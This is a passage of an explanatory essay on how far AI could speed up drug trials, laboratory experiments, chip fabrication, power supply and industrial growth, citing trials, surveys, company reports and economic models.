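Here r is the fracture risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes two groups of equal size, the usual 5% threshold for a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that 1% of untreated patients have the relevant kind of fracture each year and that the drug prevents 30% of these fractures. Then r is 0.7 and the trial needs about 247 fractures. Observing that many takes about 29,000 patient-years, or nearly 10,000 people followed for three years, which is at the lower end of the range for real trials.

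A company that is 99% sure its drug prevents 30% of fractures needs just as many patients to prove it as one that is only hopeful. But a trial of a more effective drug can be smaller or shorter. If the drug prevented 60% of fractures, 37 fractures would be enough to prove it, and a trial could record that many in three years with 1,800 people, or in a little over six months with 10,000. So Asimov Press is right about drugs that are more likely to work, but it underestimates what drugs that work better could do. Amodei seems to have drugs that work better in mind, since he says in the interview that the present system grew up around drugs that "barely work".

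Even so, a six-month trial could not show whether the benefit lasts or whether side effects appear after two years. The same limit applies to rentosertib. When a trial compares averages, such as lung capacity, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter of the patients. Enrolment could then take six or seven months instead of 26, but the last patient would still take the drug for 52 weeks. The trial would therefore take longer than Patel's one year, even before anyone analysed the results.

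Cancer drugs that worked better in early trials have historically taken only slightly less time to develop. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* compared the share of patients whose tumours responded in phase I with total development time, for drugs that the FDA later approved. The correlation was −0.29, which means that response rates account for about 8% of the variation in development time.

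### Surrogate endpoints

When the outcome that matters takes years to appear, regulators sometimes accept a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that they expect to predict it. For example, tumour shrinkage can stand in for longer survival. In osteoporosis, bone density is an obvious candidate because doctors can measure it in every patient, but only a few break a bone.

Surrogates can save a lot of time. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval, an FDA route that often relies on surrogates, tend to finish clinical development about three years sooner, though part of that gap may exist because these drugs treat different diseases. Surrogates also influence what companies work on. In a study cited by Asimov Press, about 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers rested on surrogate endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumours.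 Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment, which the researchers attributed to shorter trials that leave more of a drug's patent life.

A surrogate misleads when a drug changes the measurement without improving the outcome. For example, doctors once hoped fluoride would treat osteoporosis because it makes the bones of the spine denser. In a four-year placebo-controlled trial, patients taking fluoride gained a lot of bone density but did not have significantly fewer spinal fractures, and they had more fractures elsewhere. The new bone was apparently not strong, so measuring only its density would have made fluoride look like a success.

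Researchers therefore have to show that a surrogate predicts the real outcome, which requires trials in which they measured both. Shaywitz, who worked on such measurements at the drug company Merck, recalls that his colleagues needed a lot of validation before they would stop a programme because of one, and says that regulators demand far more. AI could help find promising surrogates in old trial data, but a surrogate for a disease with no successful drugs would still need at least one slow trial to confirm it. After that, every similar drug could benefit, including competitors'. Shaywitz sees this as a reason for public funders and disease foundations to pay for the work, since a single company would capture little of the value.

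### The Covid-19 vaccine

Covid-19 vaccines show how much faster testing can go when a disease is spreading quickly and governments pay for speed. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D* (2021) gives an average of seven months from the first trial to emergency authorisation. For vaccines approved in the previous five years, the median development time was nine years and four months. The figures are not quite comparable because emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval.

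Moderna's vaccine took slightly longer than that average. It consists of messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a viral protein, so its developers could design it directly from the virus's genetic sequence.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine from the published sequence | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing the trial | to 16 March | 63 |
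| Phases I and II, until phase III began | to 27 July | 133 |
| Phase III and emergency authorisation | to 18 December | 144 |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days, and even that depended on years of earlier laboratory work on related coronaviruses, from which researchers had learned which protein to use and how to stabilise it.

Most of the time savings came from overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. Moderna started phase II before it had finished phase I, and phase III before it had complete results from phase II. It manufactured doses on a large scale before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, because the US government had agreed to bear much of the cost if it failed. Regulators looked at data as they came in. These changes removed the gaps in which a company normally waits for results before risking more money, but they didn't make any biological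 process faster.

Volunteers still had to wait four weeks between their two doses. Investigators then had to wait until enough of the roughly 30,000 participants had caught Covid-19 to compare the groups, and the FDA wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose. The autumn wave of infections shortened the wait for cases. For a rare disease, the same design would have taken years, however good the vaccine was. Amodei himself mentions in the interview that it also took a year and a half to get the vaccine out to everyone.

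### Which delays could reform remove?

Biological time in a trial includes the weeks between doses, the months before a scar or tumour changes, and the years before late side effects appear. Better surrogate endpoints and stronger drugs can reduce how much of this time a trial needs. Institutional delay includes the time spent arranging contracts with hospitals, repeating ethics reviews, preparing the application and waiting in the regulator's queue. Recruitment is partly biological and partly institutional. The number of patients depends on the disease, but how quickly a trial reaches them depends on how many hospitals take part and how long each takes to start.

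Several reforms could reduce the institutional delays. Standard contracts and a single ethics review for all sites would let hospitals start sooner. Permanent trial networks would keep staff and procedures in place between studies. Platform trials test several drugs under one protocol with a shared placebo group, so they need fewer patients per drug. Combining phases II and III in one study removes the gap between them. Under rolling review, regulators read each part of an application as soon as it is ready, as they did for the Covid-19 vaccines.

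Rentosertib's timetable gives a rough idea of how much time this could save. If Insilico Medicine enrolled patients twice as fast, and application and review took three months instead of nine, the last stretch would shrink from 48 months to 29. The 19 months saved would be about as large as the company's claimed gain in discovery. Twelve of the remaining 29 months would be spent treating the last patient.

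Investors doubt that AI will help much with recruitment soon. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects it to help with statistics and documents once a trial has enrolled its patients, but not with negotiating and running hundreds of sites. Amodei worries about approvals. He thinks AI will discover drugs so much faster that the "pipeline will get jammed up", and he wants regulators to prepare for many more drugs with clear benefits. Delays could start earlier, in the trials themselves. If AI produces ten candidates for a disease like pulmonary fibrosis instead of two, their trials will compete for the same patients, and each could take longer to fill.

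## What happens to experiments when AI plans and runs them?

Laboratory experiments are a promising place to turn faster thinking into faster results. Drug trials compete for patients, but a laboratory can always grow more cells, and robots can handle them overnight. Several companies now let AI models choose experiments that robots then carry out. How much time this saves depends on how long the reaction itself takes compared with the rest of the process.

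### The clock of the bench

Cells and animals multiply at very different rates. The table gives rounded textbook values for good conditions. Ten generations turn one cell into about a thousand.

| Organism | One generation | Ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | 20 minutes | just over 3 hours |
| Baker's yeast | 90 minutes | 15 hours |
| Human cells in a dish | about a day | 10 days |
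| Fruit fly | 10 days | just over 3 months |
| Mouse | about 10 weeks | about 2 years |

These times limit how fast standard laboratory methods can go. Biologists usually let bacteria grow overnight, and inserting a new gene and confirming that it is there takes roughly a week. Making a human cell line with a permanent genetic change takes a month or more, and establishing a line of genetically modified mice can take most of a year.

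Mouse breeders have nevertheless found a way to save time. To move a mutation from one strain into another, they traditionally cross the animals for about ten generations. If they test each litter's DNA and breed only from the pups that already carry most of the new strain's genome, about five generations are enough. Each generation still takes ten weeks, but the project finishes about a year sooner. Choosing which pups to breed this way halves n, the number of steps in the formula n(d + t).

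### How a self-driving laboratory works

An automated or "self-driving" laboratory repeats a loop of four steps:

1. An AI model proposes a batch of experiments, based on the goal and all the results so far.
2. Software checks that the equipment can carry them out and translates them into instructions for the robots.
3. Robots mix the ingredients, move the samples between instruments and start the reactions.
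4. Instruments measure the outcome and send the data back to the model, which uses them to propose the next batch.

The model can be a large language model or a much simpler statistical program that estimates how untried combinations would turn out. Either way, the loop can remove three kinds of waiting. Robots work through nights and weekends, results go straight to the model instead of waiting for an analyst, and if the model selects experiments well, the laboratory skips those that would have produced little useful information.

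The value of working at night depends on how long the reaction takes. Suppose each experiment builds on the last and needs 15 minutes of handling. A person works eight hours a day, five days a week, and can leave a reaction running after going home.

| Length of reaction | Person, experiments per week | Robot, experiments per week | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 35 | 134 | 3.8 times |
| 20 hours | 5 | 8.3 | 1.7 times |
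| 10 days | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 times |

So robots that run around the clock greatly help a chemist whose reactions take an hour, but barely help a biologist who has to wait ten days for cells to grow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, concedes that "even automation cannot rush nature's clock" and adds that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says that so far people can mainly automate some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder.

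### GPT-5 and protein production

The most detailed biological example comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which connected GPT-5, a model from August 2025, to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes the companies' search for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. In this method, researchers add DNA and a mixture of other ingredients to the contents of broken-open bacteria. The right mixture is hard to find because there are far too many combinations to try them all.

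The task suited automation. The test protein glows, so an instrument can read the yield directly, and a reaction takes about a day. GPT-5 designed each plate to hold four copies of each of 78 mixtures, and software rejected designs the robots could not carry out. In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures, or roughly 200 a day. Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed in the main experiment had fundamental flaws.

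The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that people ran by hand in small tubes, which give higher yields than the plates.

It is hard to say how much of the saving is due to GPT-5. By the published figures, the new mixture costs about 23% less per litre and yields 27% more protein. Most of the saving per litre comes from using less bacterial extract and less DNA, in amounts that the standard set-up fixed in advance. GPT-5 did find combinations that gave high yields despite the smaller amounts. Before anyone showed it the paper describing the previous record, it also suggested several ingredients that had been important to that record. But performance jumped in the fourth of six rounds, and nobody can now separate the causes, because the team gave GPT-5 that paper, internet access and more data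 in that round and had also improved the DNA and the extract.

The six rounds took six months, but most reactions ran for only 20 hours. Six in a row would take five days, or about 3% of that time. The rest presumably went to passing hundreds of plates through shared instruments, buying ingredients for GPT-5's designs, and fixing problems with the liquids. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes sat for up to 30 hours instead of 20. The last three rounds took only two months, which suggests that the team got faster with practice.

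OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) claims more broadly that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories are "built to remove that constraint". In this project, more equipment and better organisation could probably have made each round much shorter, because the biology itself needed so little time. They would not shorten an experiment on mice as much, because the biology takes longer.

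People also did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and tested new stock solutions by hand. Smith and colleagues report that ingredients and consumables, rather than staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in such a laboratory. That limits the savings from cheaper labour. The team also tried one of the top mixtures on twelve other proteins, and only six reached a yield high enough to see in a standard test.

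The team also tried to screen GPT-5's designs before running them by having another language model criticise them as a senior scientist would. The top mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, so the researchers could not establish that the criticism helped. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that a model can save experiments just by thinking harder about which ones to run. The team did not compare GPT-5 with a simpler way of choosing mixtures, so we can't tell how many experiments the model saved.

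### Measured gains in materials research

Materials researchers have made that comparison more often. They calculate an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a given result divided by the number the AI-guided laboratory needs. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji et al., 2025) reviewed the published values and found a median of six. At that median, a project that needs 60 experiments under the reference strategy would need ten with AI guidance.

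A sixfold reduction would help a lot in any field with slow experiments. But these studies often compare against random sampling, and a competent chemist doesn't choose experiments at random, so the gain over an expert is probably smaller. Most of the studies also concern problems that researchers can describe with a handful of adjustable quantities, such as temperature and concentration, unlike the problem of working out why a cell line keeps dying.

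Other researchers have changed how the experiment works. A group at North Carolina State University makes quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light of a particular colour, in liquid flowing through thin tubes. Its earlier system mixed the ingredients, waited up to an hour for the reaction to finish, and then took a measurement. In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) instead varied the mixture continuously and measured it as it flowed past, as often as every half second. They collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. The crystals form no faster than before, but the laboratory now collects data while they form, so part of the earlier wait was due to the design of the experiment.

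Speed is of little use, however, if the results are misinterpreted. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets were supposedly new and had been chosen with the help of computer predictions. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data that the A-Lab's software had used to identify its products and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged in a less orderly way than the predictions assumed.

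The A-Lab's robots ran experiments around the clock. The weak point was the software step of identifying what they had made. Errors in that step do more damage in a fast loop, because the model plans its next experiments based on false successes.

Another well-known paper on materials research, published in 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that AI had greatly increased discoveries at a large industrial laboratory. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), an essay from Google DeepMind on AI in science, linked to it, and many others cited it. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. The paper therefore supports no conclusion about AI's effect on research.

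### More ideas than anyone can test

Few scientists have access to a self-driving laboratory. Most use AI to read, write code and think of hypotheses, which they then test in the usual way. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), mostly economists at Google and Google DeepMind, studied what happens when scientists work like this. They used a survey, 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

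*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports on a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and in the physical sciences and engineering closer to a third did.

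This is roughly what one would expect if AI speeds up the early stages of research but not the later ones. But the numbers measure what scientists believe about their own work, not how long their projects took. Hall points out that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Most did not report that their bottleneck had moved to a later stage.

Checking AI output also uses up part of the time saved. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking its output. At the average saving of seven hours, these people would keep at most a little over five. The time needed for checking varies a great deal by field. The burden is heaviest in health and the life sciences, where checking a prediction can mean running the experiment, while a mathematician can often check a proof on a computer.

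The value of a longer list of hypotheses depends on their quality, which the survey did not measure. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and AI raises the supply from ten to thirty, the laboratory will still get ten results a month. Those results will be better only if somebody can tell which ideas are most promising. Codreanu told Gamble that he was optimistic about using AI to rank hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value. Gamble points out that these criteria can conflict, because an idea that is easy to test might add little, while a costlier and less certain one might be worth far more. About half of the respondents said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, so researchers may test the easiest ideas instead of more valuable ones.

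Gary Peltz of Stanford used Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system that generates and ranks hypotheses, to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates from his own reading, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the system's three worked and neither of his did. Google DeepMind presents this as a success, and Peltz would certainly have lost time if he had tested only his own choices. But five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert. A random split of the five into groups of three and two would put both working drugs in the group of three 30% of the time.

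Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a feature in *Nature*, describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked the AI system Co-Scientist how to attack MYC, a protein whose activity is uncontrolled in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent nearly an hour correcting the system, which had mistaken the target for the drug. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, came up with 108 strategies and rejected all but one. Her colleague said they had never thought of anything like the remaining strategy. Weeks later she repeated the request but specified the time and money available for a doctorate, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis.

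Pertl's second request seems the more useful measure of a research tool, because a hypothesis that nobody has the resources to test only makes the backlog longer. More testing capacity would also help by shortening the queue, though each experiment would still take as long to run. Google DeepMind notes that many scientists already struggle to get time in experimental facilities, and that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated ones.

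### Can AI advice replace bench skill?

AI might make people more competent at the experiments that robots can't do, but Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge who has built robot scientists, is sceptical. Infobae quotes him as saying that the protocols AI writes are usually not very good and are more like recipes.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial. They were mainly concerned that advice that helps a student could also help someone make a dangerous virus. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but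 no language models. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With nine successes in total, the trial could have detected only a very large difference, so this result alone doesn't show that AI was useless.

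The secondary results slightly favour AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. It also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

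The transcripts help explain why the gain was modest. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in a task that required exact DNA sequences and materials, the models frequently gave wrong ones. People with AI submitted their first orders for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos, unlike a chatbot's text, show what a procedure should look like. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

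The models in this trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes about sequences and materials, which would remove one cause of failure. But beginners would still lack manual skill, and anyone who contaminated a culture would still need days to grow another.

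## How fast can factories, chips and power plants be built?

A silicon wafer spends three to five months in a chip factory before it holds finished AI processors. The factory takes years to build, and so can the power supply for the data centre that will use the processors. Physics accounts for only part of this time, and queues, permits and companies' fear of building too much account for much of the rest.

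### Making a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a wafer layer by layer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it through a mask, etch away material and inspect the result. A complex chip can take 1,400 steps. EmbeddedRelated, citing the Semiconductor Industry Association, reports that processing a wafer took about 12 weeks on average in 2021 and 14 to 20 weeks with advanced processes. Packaging and testing can add another six weeks.

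Engineers often measure chip fabrication time in days per mask layer. Robert Leachman, an industrial engineer at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering in 2017 that fabs averaged 1 to 1.5 days per layer, so a chip with 80 layers would take 80 to 120 days. He added that chip complexity had grown faster than machine productivity. Making a chip therefore took longer than before, even though the tools were faster and the factories better run.

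For most of those days nothing happens to the wafer. It sits in front of a machine and waits its turn, because the machines are so expensive that owners want to keep them busy. The simplest textbook model of a queue, with one machine and random arrivals, shows why this causes long waits:

time at the machine = processing time / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the machine is busy. A wafer spends twice its processing time at a machine that is busy half the time, five times at 80% and ten times at 90%. Real fabs have several machines of each type and control when wafers arrive, so their delays are shorter but still rise steeply near full capacity.

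A fab could thus finish each wafer much sooner by starting fewer of them, but its total output would fall, which is the wrong trade in a shortage. Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* explains that chipmakers ran their fabs closer to full capacity during the 2021 shortage. AI could help by scheduling work more evenly, since queues come largely from breakdowns and uneven arrivals. But it could not shorten the hours a wafer has to spend in a furnace.

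### Building the fab and its machines

Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip plants, has compared construction times by region. The figures below come from the Tom's Hardware article *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

| Region | Months before construction starts | Months of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
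| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |

A chip factory takes 19 months longer to complete in the United States than in Taiwan. Eight of those months come from permitting and design. The other eleven come from construction, partly because Taiwanese builders work around the clock. Permits can also hold up construction, so the two categories overlap. C. C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, complained that every step in Arizona requires a permit, according to Reuters reporter Wen-Yee Lee.

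Labour also limits how fast fabs can be built. A leading-edge fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, so finishing one in 13 months would take about 13,000 people working 48 hours a week. Fortune (2025) reported that Wei told President Trump a five-year expansion in Arizona would be "very, very difficult" because skilled workers were scarce. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about five years from groundbreaking to production. The company plans to take about two years for later ones because it has learned how to build there, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*.

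Some of the time spent on permits serves a purpose. Fabs use many specialised chemicals and gases, and *No Permits No Fabs*, a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, quotes a White House finding that permits limit harms companies have little financial reason to avoid. An AI system could draft the applications quickly, but the permitting authority's review would then become the longest step.

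A finished chip factory still needs machines, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Building and testing one took about 22 weeks until recently, and ASML now aims for 15 to 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The company is saving time by testing less, and it is also converting research clean-room space to production. Because each machine takes up clean-room space while it is being built, the shorter build time would let the same space produce about 1.4 times as many machines.

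ASML's customers wait more than a year from order to delivery, and most of that wait comes before ASML starts assembly. ASML plans to raise capacity by 30% for 2027 and is preparing a similar increase for 2028, but by October 2026 it expected demand to exceed its output in both years. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that some customers were already asking about orders for 2030. ASML has also started building a second Dutch site, whose first phase should be ready in 2029, according to cash.ch's *KI-Boom treibt Chipausrüster ASML an*.

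AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. SK Hynix, the leading supplier, expects the memory shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). SK Hynix's new packaging plant in Indiana should have a working clean room in the second half of 2028 but won't produce in volume until the third quarter of 2029.

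Estimates of how long it takes to build a memory fab vary. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK hynix's parent company, said at least three years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to double wafer production within five years, chief says* (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026), reporting on the same appearance, says he estimated more than five years for an undeveloped site. A few months earlier, he had said that extra wafers take at least four to five years, according to Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns* (2026).

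A memory maker benefits when customers expect a long shortage, so these forecasts deserve some suspicion. Yang and Li (2026) report in *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027* that the bank UBS makes a more limited forecast, of undersupply until at least the second quarter of 2028. They also report that investors worry South Korea's plan to double its memory capacity within five years could leave manufacturers exposed in a downturn. A company that holds back until it knows whether demand will last needs information that faster construction would not provide.

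| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Processing an advanced wafer | 14 to 20 weeks | Mostly queues, then physics |
| Permits and design before construction | 6 months in Taiwan, 14 in the US | Permits and thought |
| Constructing the fab | 13 months in Taiwan, 24 in the US | Physical work, working hours, some permits |
| Building and testing an EUV machine | 22 weeks, falling to 15 or 16 | Physical work and checking |
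| Receiving an EUV machine after ordering it | over a year | Mostly queues and parts |
| Adding memory wafers | 4 to 5 years | All of these, plus caution about demand |

### Power

Electricity supply has similar queues. GE Vernova, a large American maker of gas turbines, ended 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reserved production slots. It planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year, so a new customer faced a wait of roughly four years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that in mid-2025 the average wait was 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. Making one turbine or transformer takes far less time, so customers are mostly waiting for factory capacity.

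Connecting a plant to the grid involves more institutional delay. The grid operator has to study how each new plant would affect the network and decide who pays for upgrades. Many applicants drop out, which forces the operator to repeat studies. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the typical American project completed in 2023 took about five years to go from connection request to commercial operation.

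China builds power plants much faster than the United States. Its annual electricity generation doubled from about 5,000 terawatt-hours in 2012 to 10,000 in 2024, while American generation grew very little. In May 2025, Chinese solar developers, rushing to finish projects before pricing rules changed, connected about 93 gigawatts in one month. That was nearly twice the capacity the United States added from all sources in 2024, although solar panels produce only a fraction of their rated power on average. A deadline can greatly speed up the last stage of construction, at least when the panels, land and grid connections are already in place.

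### How much money and effort can save

The United States tried something similar with its whole industrial base in the Second World War. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942 and had the carmakers produce weapons instead. Ford had begun building a bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan in the spring of 1941, and the first complete bombers left it in the autumn of 1942. But the plant struggled to find and keep workers and didn't reach its goal of about one bomber an hour until 1944, so getting it to work well took as long as building it.

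American aircraft production rose from roughly 13,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, doubling every 16 to 17 months. The whole economy grew by only about three quarters over the same years. Aircraft production could grow so fast because the government took workers, metal and machine tools from other uses.

Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, is a more recent example. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built the centre with 100,000 Nvidia processors in 122 days in 2024, then doubled the number of processors in another 92 days. It saved time by moving into an empty appliance factory. The grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines and ran them without an air permit, arguing that temporary machines didn't need one. Residents protested about the pollution. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the data centre started operating.

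The 122 days also leave out the slowest steps. Nvidia's suppliers had already made the processors, or were making them, in fabs that had taken years to build. xAI could pay to get scarce chips and turbines ahead of other buyers, but if every AI company had done so, the total supply would barely have changed in the short run.

### From AI managers to robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that AI could eventually make industry grow much faster than this. They expect three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which Hadshar and Davidson think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots take over the physical work and build more robots and factories, so the whole system doubles about once a year. Finally, much smaller machines copy themselves within days or weeks.

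In the AI-directed stage, an AI that could watch a novice electrician work and correct mistakes might ease the shortage of skilled labour that Wei described. But a tenfold increase within a few years seems too high. Wartime America took four years to raise aircraft production about sevenfold, even though it could divert resources from the rest of the economy. In the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, chatbots gave laboratory novices only modest help, though an AI that can see the work might do better.

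To replace workers, robots have to be capable and reliable. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. He concludes that robots' bodies are good enough and that they mainly lack a competent mind. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Remote control shows that machines can do skilled work, but people use it where nobody can be present, so it provides little evidence about whether robots could match a factory worker's speed and cost.

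Reliability is another obstacle. A robot that performs each step correctly 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning system scored 26%, including partial credit. Newer systems have probably improved on that, and factories are more orderly than homes, but the result was still far below what running a factory without people would require.

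Binder agrees that current AI is not close to doing all human work. His argument is about what would happen if AI could do it. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. At 40 useful hours a week, it would still pay for itself in 25 weeks, so the case for buying robots doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

### How quickly could industry double?

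An economy that doubles every D years is 2^(T/D) times as large after T years. After ten years, it would be 1,024 times as large with a one-year doubling time, 32 times with a two-year doubling time and only four times with a five-year doubling time.

Binder estimates how quickly the economy's output could double if robots did all the work and almost all output went into more machines, factories and power plants. He uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction times. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy reinvests much less because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories.

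A simple model shows why construction times don't slow growth more. Suppose the economy would double every year if each new factory could start producing immediately, but factories take L years to build. The capacity that opens today then comes from investments that a smaller economy made L years ago, so the growth rate r satisfies

r = 0.69 × e^(−rL)

and the doubling time is 0.69/r.

| Construction time for every factory | Doubling time |
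|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 19 months, like a Taiwanese fab | 1.8 years |
| 38 months, like an American fab | 2.4 years |
| 5 years, like a memory fab on a new site | 3.1 years |

If only a few kinds of factory take that long, they slow growth even less, provided someone starts building them early enough. The memory shortage arose because demand grew before enough factories were built, and a sudden arrival of capable AI could cause many such shortages at once. In Binder's simulations of the transition, growth starts slowly, with overall production taking several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. The first doubling of electricity generation would be three times as fast as China's recent one.

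Industry is growing much more slowly today than in his estimate for full automation. ASML's planned growth of 30% a year implies a doubling time of 2.6 years, and SK Hynix aims to double its wafer capacity in five years. Factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, about as many as in each of the three years before, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Binder expects annual robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years of AI that can do human work. Getting from half a million to 20 million in five years would mean doubling about every 11.5 months, faster than American aircraft production grew in the war. Today's slower growth doesn't refute the estimate, which is for a world where robots can do all the work.

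Binder also answers the usual objections. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in ore prices would slow growth little. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but a scarce speciality, such as installing chipmaking equipment, would become a bottleneck much sooner.

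The tables may also hide bottlenecks. In them, an industry's output grows when its inputs grow, but more steel, electricity and robots would not immediately create a second maker of EUV machines. Even very capable AI would need time to rebuild such expertise, because engineers have to build and test the machines. It is hard to say how much this would add to the doubling time, and Binder's assumption of unchanged technology is pessimistic in other ways.

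On regulation, Binder argues that factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them, and that competition would make restraint hard to sustain. In an interview with Forethought, he defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. Taiwan builds fabs twice as fast as the United States, which partly supports him. But TSMC is expanding in Arizona despite the delays, so speed alone doesn't decide where industry goes. A country with quick permits would still depend on suppliers in slower ones, as Taiwan depends on ASML.

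Hadshar and Davidson's last stage is the most speculative. They base it on biology and on experience curves, which describe how costs fall as total production grows. Bacteria can double in 20 minutes, but they do so in warm broth that contains everything they need, and they make only more bacteria. A tiny machine that could also produce turbines or processors does not exist, and inventing one would take many experiments before its doubling time mattered.

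## Can better reasoning replace experiments?

The number of experiments an invention takes depends partly on how well the inventor reasons. A better reasoner may learn more from each experiment, or find the answer in the results of an old one. If AI systems became good enough at this, slow cells and factories would delay them much less than they delay people.

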